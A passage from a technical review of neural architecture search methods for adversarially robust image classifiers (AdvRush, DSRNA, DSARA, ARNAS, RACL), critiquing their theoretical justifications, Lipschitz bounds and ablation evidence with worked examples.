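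Mok and colleagues set $h$ to 1.5. A step of that length, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each one by 0.027, or about 7/255 if the values run from 0 to 1. The step is in the direction that FGSM uses. So on that pixel scale, AdvRush in effect builds an FGSM example for each validation image, at close to the usual bound of 8/255, and then computes the gradient there instead of the loss.

The search runs for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, with the training images split as in DARTS. The first 50 epochs are a warm-up with ordinary DARTS updates, since the landscape of a randomly initialised supernet is uninformative. The penalty applies only in the last ten epochs, with $\gamma = 0.01$, and only to the architecture parameters. The weights train on clean images throughout. When the penalty starts, $L_\lambda$ falls more steeply than in a plain DARTS run of the same length, so the architecture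 updates make the supernet smoother.

### Does the theory cover a choice between architectures?

To justify the penalty, Mok and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhao and colleagues that links $\lambda_{max}$ to the worst loss an attacker can cause. The theorem is about one architecture with two sets of weights, one from ordinary training and one from adversarial training, and a curved path of intermediate weights that joins them. It assumes that the clean loss is the same everywhere on the path. It also assumes that the loss near an image is approximately quadratic:

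$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient. If $g$ points along the direction of greatest curvature, and the attacker may move the image a distance of up to $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation goes straight in that direction, and the loss there is

$$L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2 \lambda_{max}$$

If the first two terms are fixed, more curvature means a higher worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that the first term is fixed, but neither assumption fixes the second, which is the slope. So even along the path, more curvature means a higher worst-case loss only if the slope does not change much in the opposite direction.

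AdvRush has to choose between architectures that can differ in clean loss, slope and how well the gradient lines up with the curvature. Suppose two architectures both have a clean loss of 0.3, and an attacker can move the image by 0.25. The first has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 2, so its worst-case loss is 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.0625, or about 0.61. The second has a slope of 0.2 and a curvature of 6, so its worst-case loss is 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.1875, or about 0.54. A search that minimized only curvature would pick the first architecture, even though the second is more robust.

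The quadratic approximation is also doubtful at the size of a normal attack. It holds for small perturbations, but a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value allows a total Euclidean change of about 1.7 across the image, which is 55 times the limit for a single value.

Finally, Mok and colleagues measure curvature only at the end of the path where the weights come from ordinary training, because measuring it along the whole path would be infeasible. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the penalty, but whether the penalty works has to be tested experimentally. In their landscape plots, AdvRush looks smoother than P-DARTS after both ordinary and adversarial training, but this compares only two networks. They trained twelve architectures from the DARTS search space, and correlating $L_\lambda$ with robust accuracy across all twelve would have tested the idea much more directly.

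### How much the penalty contributes

Mok and colleagues repeated the search with five values of $\gamma$ and also ran plain DARTS, which amounts to $\gamma = 0$, for the same 60 epochs. The first three accuracy columns in the table are for adversarially trained networks, and the last is for the same architectures after ordinary training.

| $\gamma$ | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | FGSM after ordinary training |
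|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DARTS) | 84.01% | 52.03% | – | – |
| 0.001 | 85.65% | 52.70% | 49.13% | 47.54% |
| 0.005 | 85.68% | 52.93% | 49.62% | 56.57% |
| 0.01 | 87.30% | 53.07% | 50.05% | 55.91% |
| 0.02 | 83.15% | 53.42% | 49.60% | 48.46% |
| 0.1 | 83.03% | 53.67% | 49.11% | 50.75% |

PGD-20 accuracy rises at every step down the table. Six numbers in random order would have only a 1 in 720 chance of doing this, so the penalty probably has an effect. But the effect is small, at 1.6 points over the whole range, and it doesn't appear under AutoAttack, where accuracy is the same with the largest penalty as with the smallest.

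The last column, accuracy after ordinary training, has no trend, which is harder to reconcile with the idea behind AdvRush. The penalty's effect should be clearest in this column, because the search measures smoothness on a supernet that has only had ordinary training. P-DARTS, which has no penalty, scored 54.51% on this test, higher than three of the five penalised networks. Kendall's tau between the PGD-20 column and the last column is zero for those five networks.

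In the first row, which isolates the effect of the penalty, AdvRush scores one point higher than DARTS under PGD-20. But another DARTS network, in Mok and colleagues' main comparison, scored 50.45%, which is 1.6 points lower than the DARTS network in the first row. Two networks from the same search algorithm can therefore differ by more than AdvRush's lead. Several complete searches with the penalty and several without it would show how much of the lead is due to chance.

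AdvRush again ranked first when Mok and colleagues repeated the final training of seven networks with a higher weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small), reaching 54.61% accuracy under PGD-20. Plain DARTS rose from sixth place to second, with 53.14%, ahead of the other two networks from robust searches.

The clean accuracy of 87.30% may also be partly luck, since no other value of $\gamma$ gives more than 85.7%. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (Ou, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists AdvRush at 85.59% in a comparison with its own network.

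### DSRNA: penalising slope, or maximising a certificate

*DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020) also computes both losses on clean examples and adds a robustness term to the architecture update. It proposes two versions of this term.

DSRNA-Jacobian penalises the slope that AdvRush ignores. The Jacobian of a network has one row $J_k$ for each output, and the row lists how fast that output changes with each pixel value. For a small perturbation $\delta$ with no entry larger than $\varepsilon$,

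$$|f_k(x+\delta) - f_k(x)| \approx |J_k(x)\,\delta| \le \varepsilon\, \|J_k(x)\|_1$$

where $\|J_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the row. If each of the 3,072 entries has size 0.01, the sum is 30.7, and an attacker with a bound of 8/255 can shift the output by up to 0.96. The search penalises this bound, averaged over outputs and images. For attacks with a Euclidean bound, it uses the Euclidean length of the row instead.

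A network with a small Jacobian isn't always robust. Halving all the outputs halves the Jacobian without changing any decision. The clean loss limits this rescaling because it rises when the network becomes less confident about images it classifies correctly. The estimate is also first-order, so it doesn't capture how the slope changes further from the image.

The other version, DSRNA-CB, tries to maximise a certified lower bound, a perturbation size below which no attack can change the prediction. Finding the largest such size is infeasible, so DSRNA-CB uses CNN-Cert to compute an underestimate. CNN-Cert encloses the output of each operation between two linear functions. For example, if the input to a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero) lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between the lines $0.75x$ and $0.75(x+1)$. The search multiplies the bounds for each operation by its architecture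 parameter and passes them through the cells to the output. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bounds for all the others, the prediction is safe. Every step is differentiable in $\alpha$, so the search can adjust the architecture to raise the certified bound.

Hosseini and colleagues' certificate applies to the supernet with its shared weights. It doesn't carry over to the final network, because the search then discards most of the operations and trains the rest from scratch. The certificate therefore doesn't support their argument that the search is guaranteed to find robust architectures because it maximises robustness directly. On CIFAR-10, the finished DSRNA-CB network has an average certified bound of 0.0049, about 1.2/255, whereas the usual tests allow attackers 8/255.

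The only test of the design compares the two versions, and $\gamma$ was not varied. DSRNA-CB, the certified version, did slightly better under PGD-20, scoring 60.22% against 59.77% for DSRNA-Jacobian, but its search took ten times as long. The scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.1 or less.

Those scores of about 60% should be treated with caution. Both networks also have about 97.5% clean accuracy, while adversarially trained networks of this kind have about 85%. Hosseini and colleagues describe 600 epochs of final training with ordinary DARTS settings and do not mention adversarial examples. But networks trained that way have almost no accuracy under PGD, so the figures fit neither kind of training.

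The baselines in the DSRNA paper also make its robustness term look less important. SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV perturb the architecture parameters during the search without attacking any images, yet they scored 56.90% and 57.11% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. Most of what produces such high scores is present without DSRNA's objective. On ImageNet, both methods beat the two versions of DSRNA under PGD-100. Ou and colleagues report that DSRNA reaches 80.93% clean accuracy and 49.11% under PGD-20 after PGD-7 training, although their version has 2.0 million parameters and the original had 3.5 million.

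### Why attacking during the search might hurt

Mok and colleagues found that PGD Search, their name for DARTS with adversarial losses at both levels, produced a less robust network than plain DARTS, which ignores robustness. They had tested the obvious way to search for a network that does well after adversarial training. After the same final training, the PGD Search network scored 46.87% under PGD-20, compared with 52.03% for plain DARTS and 53.07% for AdvRush. Its clean accuracy, 82.25%, was also the lowest of the three. Attacking during the search also took much more computation.

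Six further runs used FGSM or PGD-7 examples in the architecture updates, either from the start or after 50 epochs of warm-up. The resulting networks scored between 46.2% and 48.8%, also below plain DARTS.

Mok and colleagues suspect that the two levels conflict when the search alternates between clean and perturbed images. That could explain the results of the six runs, where the weights train on one kind of image and the architecture on another, but not those of PGD Search, where both levels use adversarial examples.

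Size is part of the explanation, because larger networks tend to be more robust and the six networks are smaller than the five from AdvRush. The six have 2.1 to 3.0 million parameters, compared with 3.7 to 4.2 million for the AdvRush networks. The searches that produced the six chose at most two separable convolutions out of 16 operations, while the AdvRush searches chose at least seven.

One possible reason an attack pushes the search towards small networks is that the supernet is itself too small to learn from strong adversarial examples. It has fewer cells and channels than the final network, and Mądry and colleagues found that small networks can collapse under adversarial training. When a convolution's weights have learned little, a skip or pooling operation, which has no weights to learn, may give a lower loss on that edge. The search would then choose skips and pooling because they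 work better in the poorly trained supernet, even though convolutions would have worked better in the full-sized network.

If this is right, a weaker attack or a wider supernet should help, and DSARA uses both. Ou and colleagues attack the supernet with PGD-7 at a bound of only 2/255 and start with 24 channels, which they say is more than usual. They train the final network at 8/255. With these changes, DARTS with adversarial losses at both levels found a network in the ordinary search space that reached 53.98% accuracy under PGD-20, seven points above PGD Search and also higher than AdvRush.

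So attacking during the search doesn't always hurt. It's unclear which of the changes made the difference, because nobody varied the attack bound and the width separately. Ou and colleagues' ablation also doesn't list network sizes, and a larger final network could account for some of the seven points.

### DSARA: robustness first, then both losses

DSARA changes the search space as well as the objective. It searches for two normal cells instead of one, using one before the second reduction cell and the other after it. The two resulting cells have quite different structures. DSARA also keeps the number of channels constant at the second reduction cell, where DARTS networks double it.

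The search has two stages. For the first 20 epochs, it updates both the weights and the architecture parameters using the adversarial loss. For the next 10, it updates the weights as before, but updates the architecture parameters using the clean and adversarial losses together.

Adding the two losses has the drawback that a step which lowers the sum may raise one of them. DSARA avoids this with an existing method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). Let $\theta$ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the architecture parameters and $\bar\theta$ the gradient of the adversarial loss. MGDA looks for the mixture of the two with the smallest length:

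$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{0 \le \gamma \le 1} \big\|\gamma\theta + (1-\gamma)\bar\theta\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is the clean loss's share of the mixture, not the penalty strength above. For example, with two architecture parameters, the clean gradient might be $\theta = (3, 0)$ and the adversarial gradient $\bar\theta = (-1, 1)$, which have opposite signs in the first parameter. Their sum is $(2, 1)$, and a small step against it lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss. MGDA gives the clean loss a share of 5/17, so the mixture is about $(0.18, 0.71)$, and a small step against it lowers both losses by the same amount. If no mixture can lower both, MGDA makes no change.

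This protects both losses on the supernet's validation images but doesn't guarantee that the final network will perform well. When Ou and colleagues used the joint objective from the first epoch, the validation loss fell smoothly, but the final networks performed poorly. They now treat the second stage as fine-tuning and return to an earlier architecture if test performance drops sharply. If "test performance" means accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, the reported scores are somewhat inflated.

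Their ablation removes the parts of the method one or two at a time. All five searches use adversarial examples.

| Search space | Architecture objective | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | adversarial loss only | 83.51% | 53.98% |
| DSARA | adversarial loss only | 85.23% | 53.99% |
| Ordinary | two stages, MGDA | 83.16% | 51.82% |
| DSARA | two stages, plain sum | 85.04% | 53.72% |
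| DSARA | two stages, MGDA | 85.92% | 55.87% |

The new search space adds 1.7 points of clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The second stage with MGDA adds 1.9 points of robust accuracy in the new space but loses 2.2 in the ordinary one. Ou and colleagues infer that the two parts must be used together. They may be right, but they don't explain why a way of weighting gradients would help in one space and hurt in another. Each row seems to be a single search, and a gap of about two points is not much more than the 1.6-point gap between Mok and colleagues' two DARTS networks.

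Another ablation rearranges the cells and changes the number of channels. The chosen layout scored 55.87%, and the five alternatives scored between 50.74% and 53.03%. This supports the layout, but Ou and colleagues chose it because it scored highest in this comparison. The final network needs 1.27 billion FLOPs, nearly twice as many as AdvRush (669 million), with a similar number of parameters. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that some of its robustness may come from the extra computation.

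### ARNAS: both losses from the start

*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) describes ARNAS, the successor to DSARA. ARNAS keeps the search space and MGDA but drops the first stage. For all 50 epochs, it updates the weights using the adversarial loss and the architecture parameters using both losses, with the adversarial loss multiplied by 0.1 before MGDA combines the two. The attack during the search uses the full bound of 8/255.

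These settings are surprising given the earlier results, because using both losses from the start had failed for DSARA, and 8/255 is four times DSARA's search bound. If ARNAS works, a good adversarial search doesn't require a weak attack, and something else must explain why PGD Search failed. The smaller weight on the adversarial loss might be why ARNAS can skip the first stage.

The published scores can't settle this. The ARNAS and DSARA networks have the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, to two decimal places, the same accuracy under FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and AutoAttack, and the same number of parameters and FLOPs. Two searches with different schedules, attack bounds and loss weights are unlikely to produce two networks that match in every figure, so the two papers are presumably reporting the same network. They also report the same ablation of cell layouts, and the same clean accuracies,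 85.92% and 85.04%, in the test of MGDA against a fixed sum. ARNAS therefore adds no independent evidence on CIFAR-10 about the joint objective or about attacking at full strength during the search.

Ou and colleagues ran the ARNAS search four times with different random seeds and kept the ten best architectures from each run to study which operations the search tends to select. The robust accuracies of these 40 architectures would show how much results vary between searches. Among the ablations in this group, only DSRNA's reports this variation.

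### Cheaper noise, more attack strengths and a fixed backbone

In *Robust Neural Architecture Search*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) feed the supernet noisy images instead of adversarial ones, which takes less computation because generating random noise requires no gradients. They also add a term to the objective that balances accuracy against robustness.

Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, as the Jacobian example from DSRNA illustrates. With 3,072 entries of size 0.01 and a bound of 8/255, an attacker can shift the output by 0.96, because every pixel change pushes it the same way. If each pixel value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. Noise could still rank candidates correctly, since both shifts in this example grow in proportion to the slope. But the ranking could fail for networks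 that are sensitive in only a few directions, since noise will usually miss the directions an attacker will find.

Most searches attack at one strength, but an architecture that does best at 8/255 may not do best at a larger bound. WsrNAS, introduced in *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2023), instead uses more attacks to search for architectures that resist perturbations of many strengths. Running PGD-7 at five bounds would take 35 attack steps for every batch. WsrNAS reduces the computation with two added components, including a noise estimator that makes the perturbations faster to produce. Cheng and colleagues report about 40% less search time than the naive approach, better robustness overall and little effect on clean accuracy. The time saving is relative to a search that already uses many strengths, so WsrNAS can still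 take longer than a search with only one.

According to Ou and colleagues, NADAR starts from a backbone that is already accurate on clean images and searches only for an extra branch to attach to it. (This "dilation" is unrelated to dilated convolutions.) The search aims to gain as much robustness as possible from the branch while losing as little clean accuracy as possible. NADAR handles the conflict between these goals by starting from a network that already meets one of them, whereas DSARA has to balance them at every step. In their comparison, NADAR has slightly higher clean accuracy than DSARA (86.23% against 85.92%) but lower accuracy under PGD-20 (53.43% against 55.87%).

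The branch that NADAR adds to the backbone also makes the network larger, which may improve robustness regardless of the branch's structure. The natural control is the same backbone with a randomly chosen branch of equal size.

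## Search under a Lipschitz constraint

AdvRush and DSRNA penalise the way a supernet's loss or outputs change near particular images. RACL (Robust Architecture with Confidence Learning) instead tries to limit how much a network can magnify a change to any input. *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) derives this limit from the architecture parameters and adds it to a DARTS-style search as a constraint.

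### Why a small constant limits the loss

The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $\lambda$ for which

$$|g(u) - g(v)| \le \lambda\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all inputs } u \text{ and } v$$

So moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $\lambda d$. Let $g$ be the loss $L$ for a fixed label, $v$ the original image and $u$ the perturbed one. If an attacker can move the image by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, then

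$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + \lambda\,\varepsilon$$

RACL measures distance by Euclidean length, so the usual bound of 8/255 on each pixel value allows a CIFAR-10 perturbation of length up to 1.74. If the clean loss is 0.3 and the Lipschitz constant is 0.5, no attack within this bound can raise the loss above 1.17, even one that nobody has tried.

A small Lipschitz constant is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because rescaling the outputs changes the constant without changing the network's decisions, as with DSRNA's Jacobian. A small constant also doesn't make a network a good classifier, since a network that gives the same output for every image has a constant of zero. The search therefore has to reduce the clean loss while limiting the constant.

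Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *Optimising Network Architectures for Provable Adversarial Robustness*, also take the network's confidence into account. Their margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If the scores have constant $\lambda$, moving the image by $d$ can reduce the margin by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda d$. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because one score can fall while the other rises. A correct prediction is therefore safe at any distance below

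$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls such a distance a certificate. If $\lambda$ is known, computing it takes only one forward pass. With $\lambda = 1$, the correct class needs a lead of about 2.5 to be safe against every perturbation of length 1.74.

### From operations to the whole network

Every feed-forward network made of standard layers (attention aside) has a Lipschitz constant, but as Brau and colleagues point out, its value after ordinary training is unknown. Dong and colleagues estimate an upper bound from the network's parts, starting with the eight operations in the DARTS search space. They use these constants:

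- **Zero:** 0.
- **Skip:** 1.
- **Max pooling:** 1.
- **Average pooling:** $1/\sqrt{S}$, where the stride $S$ is how far the window moves at each step. This gives 1 in normal cells and 0.71 in reduction cells.
- **Convolutions:** the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Power iteration estimates it by applying the matrix and its transpose to a vector repeatedly, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most.

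The constant for max pooling is too low. In a normal cell, the 3×3 windows overlap, so each value away from the border belongs to nine windows. If a feature map is all zeros and one such value rises to 1, nine outputs rise to 1. The input has moved a distance of 1 and the output a distance of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so the Euclidean constant is 3. A constant of 1 would be right for windows that don't overlap, or for a distance that counts only the largest change.

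RACL has two kinds of architecture parameters, following PC-DARTS, a more memory-efficient version of DARTS. The parameters $\alpha$ weight the operations on a connection, and the parameters $\beta$ weight the connections into a node. For the connection from node $i$ to node $j$, and then for node $j$ as a whole, the bounds are

$$\lambda_{ij} = \sum_{o} \alpha_{o}^{(i,j)} \lambda_o, \qquad \lambda_j = \sum_{i<j} \beta^{(i,j)} \lambda_{ij}$$

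Both are sums because the change in a weighted sum is never larger than the weighted sum of the changes. For parts in series, the constants multiply. If one part can double a change and the next can triple it, the two together can magnify it at most sixfold. Dong and colleagues multiply the node bounds to get a bound for each cell, and multiply the cell bounds to get one for the network:

$$\lambda_{network} \le C \prod_{\text{cells}}\; \prod_{\text{nodes } j} \lambda_j$$

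$C$ covers the loss function and the final classifier, which the search doesn't alter.

Suppose a node takes two inputs, each with weight 0.5, and each connection is an equal mixture of a convolution with Lipschitz constant 2 and a skip with constant 1. Each connection has a bound of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and so does the node, since 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5. If each cell contains one such node, 20 cells in series have a bound of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. Lowering the convolution's constant from 2 to 1.2 reduces this to $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7.

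A bound of 3,300 guarantees almost no robustness. With $C = 1$, it allows a perturbation of length 1.74 to raise the loss by about 5,800, whereas assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. RACL's supernet has 8 cells with four intermediate nodes each, so the product has 32 factors. If each were 1.5, the bound would be about 430,000.

The product of the layers' constants is so large partly because it assumes that every layer magnifies the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1. Brau and colleagues call such estimates overly pessimistic.

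In an experiment by Gouk and Hospedales, a CIFAR-10 network trained without controlling its Lipschitz constant had a clean error of 14.5%, but their bound allowed the error to reach 100% under perturbations of Euclidean length 1/255. Penalising the product of the layer norms during training kept it small enough to give an informative bound of 26.8%, but raised the clean error to 17.6%.

### Sampling the architecture from distributions

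An ordinary search treats every architecture parameter as equally reliable. Dong and colleagues argue that some operations and connections matter more than others, so a search should also learn the uncertainty of each parameter. RACL samples each $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a log-normal distribution and learns the distribution's mean and spread.

Log-normal variables are always positive, as the bound requires. The product of independent log-normal variables is also log-normal, because their logarithms add. Their sum is not exactly log-normal, so RACL approximates it by a log-normal variable with the same mean and variance. It repeats this from operations to connections and from connections to nodes. The logarithm of the network's bound is then approximately normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

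The constraint requires the bound to stay below a chosen value $\lambda^*$ with probability at least $\eta$. In terms of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, this is

$$\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\eta)\,\sigma \le \ln \lambda^*$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Dong and colleagues use a confidence $\eta$ of 0.9, for which $\Phi^{-1}(\eta)$ is 1.28. If $\lambda^*$ were 1,000 and $\sigma$ were 1, the median bound could be at most about 280. With $\sigma = 2$, it could be at most 77. The search can therefore satisfy the constraint by choosing operations with smaller constants or by becoming more certain.

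Dong and colleagues replace $\sigma$ with $\sigma^2$ to make the constraint convex. This changes the confidence level, so a setting of 0.9 guarantees a probability of 90% only when $\sigma = 1$. The constraint requires a probability of only about 74% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99.5% at $\sigma = 2$, so the 0.9 is better treated as a tuning setting than as a probability.

The search enforces the constraint with ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which turns it into a penalty and adjusts one group of variables at a time. Let

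$$c = \mu + \Phi^{-1}(\eta)\,\sigma^2 - \ln \lambda^*$$

which is positive when the architecture breaks the constraint. The objective becomes

$$L_{CE} + \theta c + \frac{\rho}{2} c^2$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\theta$ is a multiplier that the search adjusts and $\rho$ is a fixed number. As in DARTS, the search alternates between the supernet's weights and the architecture. With the weights fixed, the architecture update has three steps:

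1. Move the means of the distributions one step down the gradient of the objective.
2. Do the same for their standard deviations, with the means fixed.
3. Add $\rho c$ to $\theta$.

While the architecture breaks the constraint, $\theta$ keeps growing, so the penalty becomes stronger. But the $c^2$ term also grows as $c$ becomes more negative, so it pushes the bound back up when the bound falls below $\lambda^*$. This makes $\lambda^*$ act more like a target than an upper limit.

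The search can also satisfy the constraint without improving the architecture. In DARTS the shares on an edge sum to one, but RACL's formulas don't require this, so the search can halve every $\alpha$. That halves every factor in the product without changing the ranking of the operations, which determines which ones remain in the finished cell. The constraint does nothing to discourage this, though the clean loss may.

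After 50 epochs, Dong and colleagues extract the finished cells much as in DARTS. They then train the network from scratch with PGD-7, without limiting the spectral norms of the new weights. Even a correct bound on the supernet would therefore guarantee nothing about the finished network, as with DSRNA's certificate.

### A counterexample to the bound

RACL's bound on the supernet is also incorrect, because it multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all the nodes in a cell. That would be right if the nodes formed a chain and the cell returned only the last node's output, but a DARTS cell concatenates the outputs of all its intermediate nodes, and some of these nodes may take the same input directly.

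Consider a cell with two nodes that both read the input $x$ and return $0.5x$. Each has a constant of 0.5, so RACL's bound for the cell is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the input moves a distance of 1, each node's output moves by 0.5, and the concatenated output moves by

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$$

The cell's true Lipschitz constant is almost three times RACL's supposed upper bound. Gouk and Hospedales give the general rule that, when outputs are concatenated, the constant of the whole under Euclidean distance is at most the square root of the sum of the parts' squared constants.

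The product can also be too high. For four parallel nodes with constants of 1.5, the rule gives 3, and the product is about 5.1. If the same four nodes form a chain, their outputs can move by 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 and 5.06, so the concatenated output can move by about 6.7. RACL assigns 5.1 to both cells, although the chain can magnify a change more than twice as much as the parallel cell. Its formula doesn't account for whether a node receives the cell's input directly or the output of a node that has already magnified the change.

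A similar error occurs between cells. Each cell takes the outputs of the two preceding cells as input, but the product treats the cells as a simple chain. If the second of three consecutive cells halves every change and the third only copies the output of the first, the halving has no effect on the third cell's output, but RACL would still include it in the product.

A valid bound would carry a separate limit for each node through the network and combine the limits at each concatenation:

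$$b_j = \sum_{i<j} \beta^{(i,j)} \lambda_{ij}\, b_i, \qquad b_{cell} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j b_j^2}$$

Here $b_i$ is an upper bound on how far the output of node $i$ can move when the image moves a distance of 1. Each of a cell's two input nodes carries the output of a preceding cell, so its $b$ is that cell's bound. The constant for max pooling would also need correcting. However, the $b_j$ depend on each other, so RACL's approximation, which treats the factors as independent, would no longer apply.

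RACL's penalty is only a heuristic. Both RACL's product and the valid bound fall when the search reduces the weight of an operation with a large Lipschitz constant, so the penalty pushes each parameter in a sensible direction. But it may get the relative importance of the parameters wrong, especially where one node feeds another.

Adding a connection with a positive weight and a nonzero constant also raises both bounds if the other weights stay the same. In the example above, a third input with weight 0.5 and constant 1.5 raises the node's bound from 1.5 to 2.25. A search that minimised the bound would therefore favour sparse wiring, but Guo and colleagues found denser cells more robust. The conflict is limited in RACL because every node in the finished cell keeps exactly two inputs. It would be more serious in RobNet's search space, where the number of connections can vary.

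### What RACL's results show

Dong and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 and adversarially trained the resulting network, which has 3.6 million parameters. It reached 83.89% clean accuracy and 49.34% under PGD-20. PC-DARTS, the search they built on, produced a network of the same size with almost the same clean accuracy (83.94%) but only 41.92% under PGD-20. (These figures are from the 2020 version of the paper. Dong and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.)

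RACL's lead over PC-DARTS is large, but robustness also varied by 8.5 points among the four networks from standard searches, which didn't consider it. AmoebaNet scored 39.47%, PC-DARTS 41.92%, DARTS 44.91% and NASNet 48.02%. RACL is only 1.3 points above NASNet, and one searched network isn't enough to tell whether the constraint produced that lead.

The comparison with RobNet is weaker. For their main results, Dong and colleagues reused the accuracies that Guo and colleagues published for RobNet-small, RobNet-medium, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. RACL is 0.2 points more accurate than RobNet-medium under PGD-20, which is too small a difference to be meaningful when different groups trained the networks. Dong and colleagues also left out RobNet-free, which was 1.5 points more accurate than RACL under PGD-20 when Mok and colleagues trained both.

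If the architecture itself limited the Lipschitz constant, the effect should also appear after ordinary training. With such training, RACL's accuracy under PGD-10 was 1.93%, compared with 0.18% for PC-DARTS. Dong and colleagues take such differences as evidence that architecture alone provides some robustness. That may be true, but RACL still misclassified 98% of the attacked images.

The ablation varies parts of the method and tests the networks after adversarial training. The table also includes PC-DARTS, which has neither the constraint nor the distributions.

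| Search | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-DARTS | 83.94% | 52.67% | 47.36% |
| Constraint without confidence learning | 84.09% | 55.50% | 48.12% |
| $\eta = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.0001$ | 85.24% | 55.54% | 45.54% |
| $\eta = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.001$ (RACL) | 83.89% | 57.44% | 53.29% |
| $\eta = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.01$ | 78.71% | 53.40% | 51.23% |
| $\eta = 0.7$, $\rho = 0.001$ | 82.15% | 55.60% | 51.17% |

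Under PGD-10, RACL scores 53.29% with confidence learning and 48.12% without it. Both searches constrain the Lipschitz bound, but the second uses ordinary architecture parameters instead of distributions, so the 5.2-point gap measures the effect of confidence learning. With the constraint alone, RACL beats PC-DARTS by only 0.8 points under PGD-10, but by 2.8 points under FGSM.

The theory explains why a smaller constant should help, but not why sampling from distributions should help so much more. Confidence learning may make the constraint more effective, but it also adds randomness to the search, which could improve the architecture for reasons unrelated to Lipschitz constants. A search with the distributions but without the constraint would separate the two explanations. The run with $\rho = 0.0001$ is the closest to such a search, and it scored below PC-DARTS, which suggests that the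 distributions don't help by themselves. However, the ablation doesn't show how much scores vary between repeated searches, and the published setting is the one that scored highest.

The ablation reports only accuracies. Measuring the finished networks' Lipschitz constants would more directly test whether RACL works as its derivation suggests. If it does, its network should magnify input changes less than the PC-DARTS network after the same training, and architectures with smaller constants should tend to be more robust.

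Evidence from a fixed architecture gives the idea some support. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple networks with about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger. The two were trained with different optimisers and controls on the weights, so the result may not carry over to a choice between architectures. Ou and colleagues class the Lipschitz constant as an indirect measure of robustness, along with curvature and certified bounds, and prefer to search on the adversarial loss.

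### Operations with built-in limits

A search could avoid RACL's penalty by allowing only operations with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the weights on each node's inputs also summed to 1, every node would have a constant of at most 1 relative to the cell's inputs taken together. Concatenating four such nodes could double the size of a change in the input, so the cell would divide its output by 2. The two inputs from earlier cells would need similar scaling. Every architecture in the search space would then have a known upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and retraining would preserve that bound as long as each operation's constant stayed at or below 1.

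Few architecture searches seem to have used only operations with built-in Lipschitz bounds. DSRNA's certified version is similar, but it computes bounds for ordinary operations instead of restricting which ones the search may use. Most work on operations with built-in bounds concerns networks designed by hand. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) notes that such networks have used a small set of building blocks, often in benchmark architectures that were then about five years old. The blocks include dense, convolutional and residual layers, but not standard attention, which has no Lipschitz bound.

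Skip connections need particular care because adding two signals can magnify a change even if neither path does. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) designs Lipschitz-limited skip connections, based on either addition or concatenation, and combines them with orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of a signal. When a block adds a linear layer's output $Wx$ to its input $x$, the exact Lipschitz constant is $\|I+W\|_2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This can be lower than the sum of the two paths' constants, which RACL's formula uses. If $W = -0.5I$, the exact constant is 0.5 and the sum is 1.5.

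Gouk and Hospedales made another change to the architecture by hand, replacing one ten-class network with ten smaller ones that each score a single class, and training them together. With the same penalty on Lipschitz constants, this lowered the certified upper bound on CIFAR-10 error from 53.7% to 48.5% for perturbations of Euclidean length 4/255. Clean error also fell slightly, from 17.6% to 17.1%. Wiring can therefore affect how much robustness one can prove with a Lipschitz bound, though these perturbations are about a hundredth as long as the largest allowed by the usual limit of 8/255 on each pixel value.

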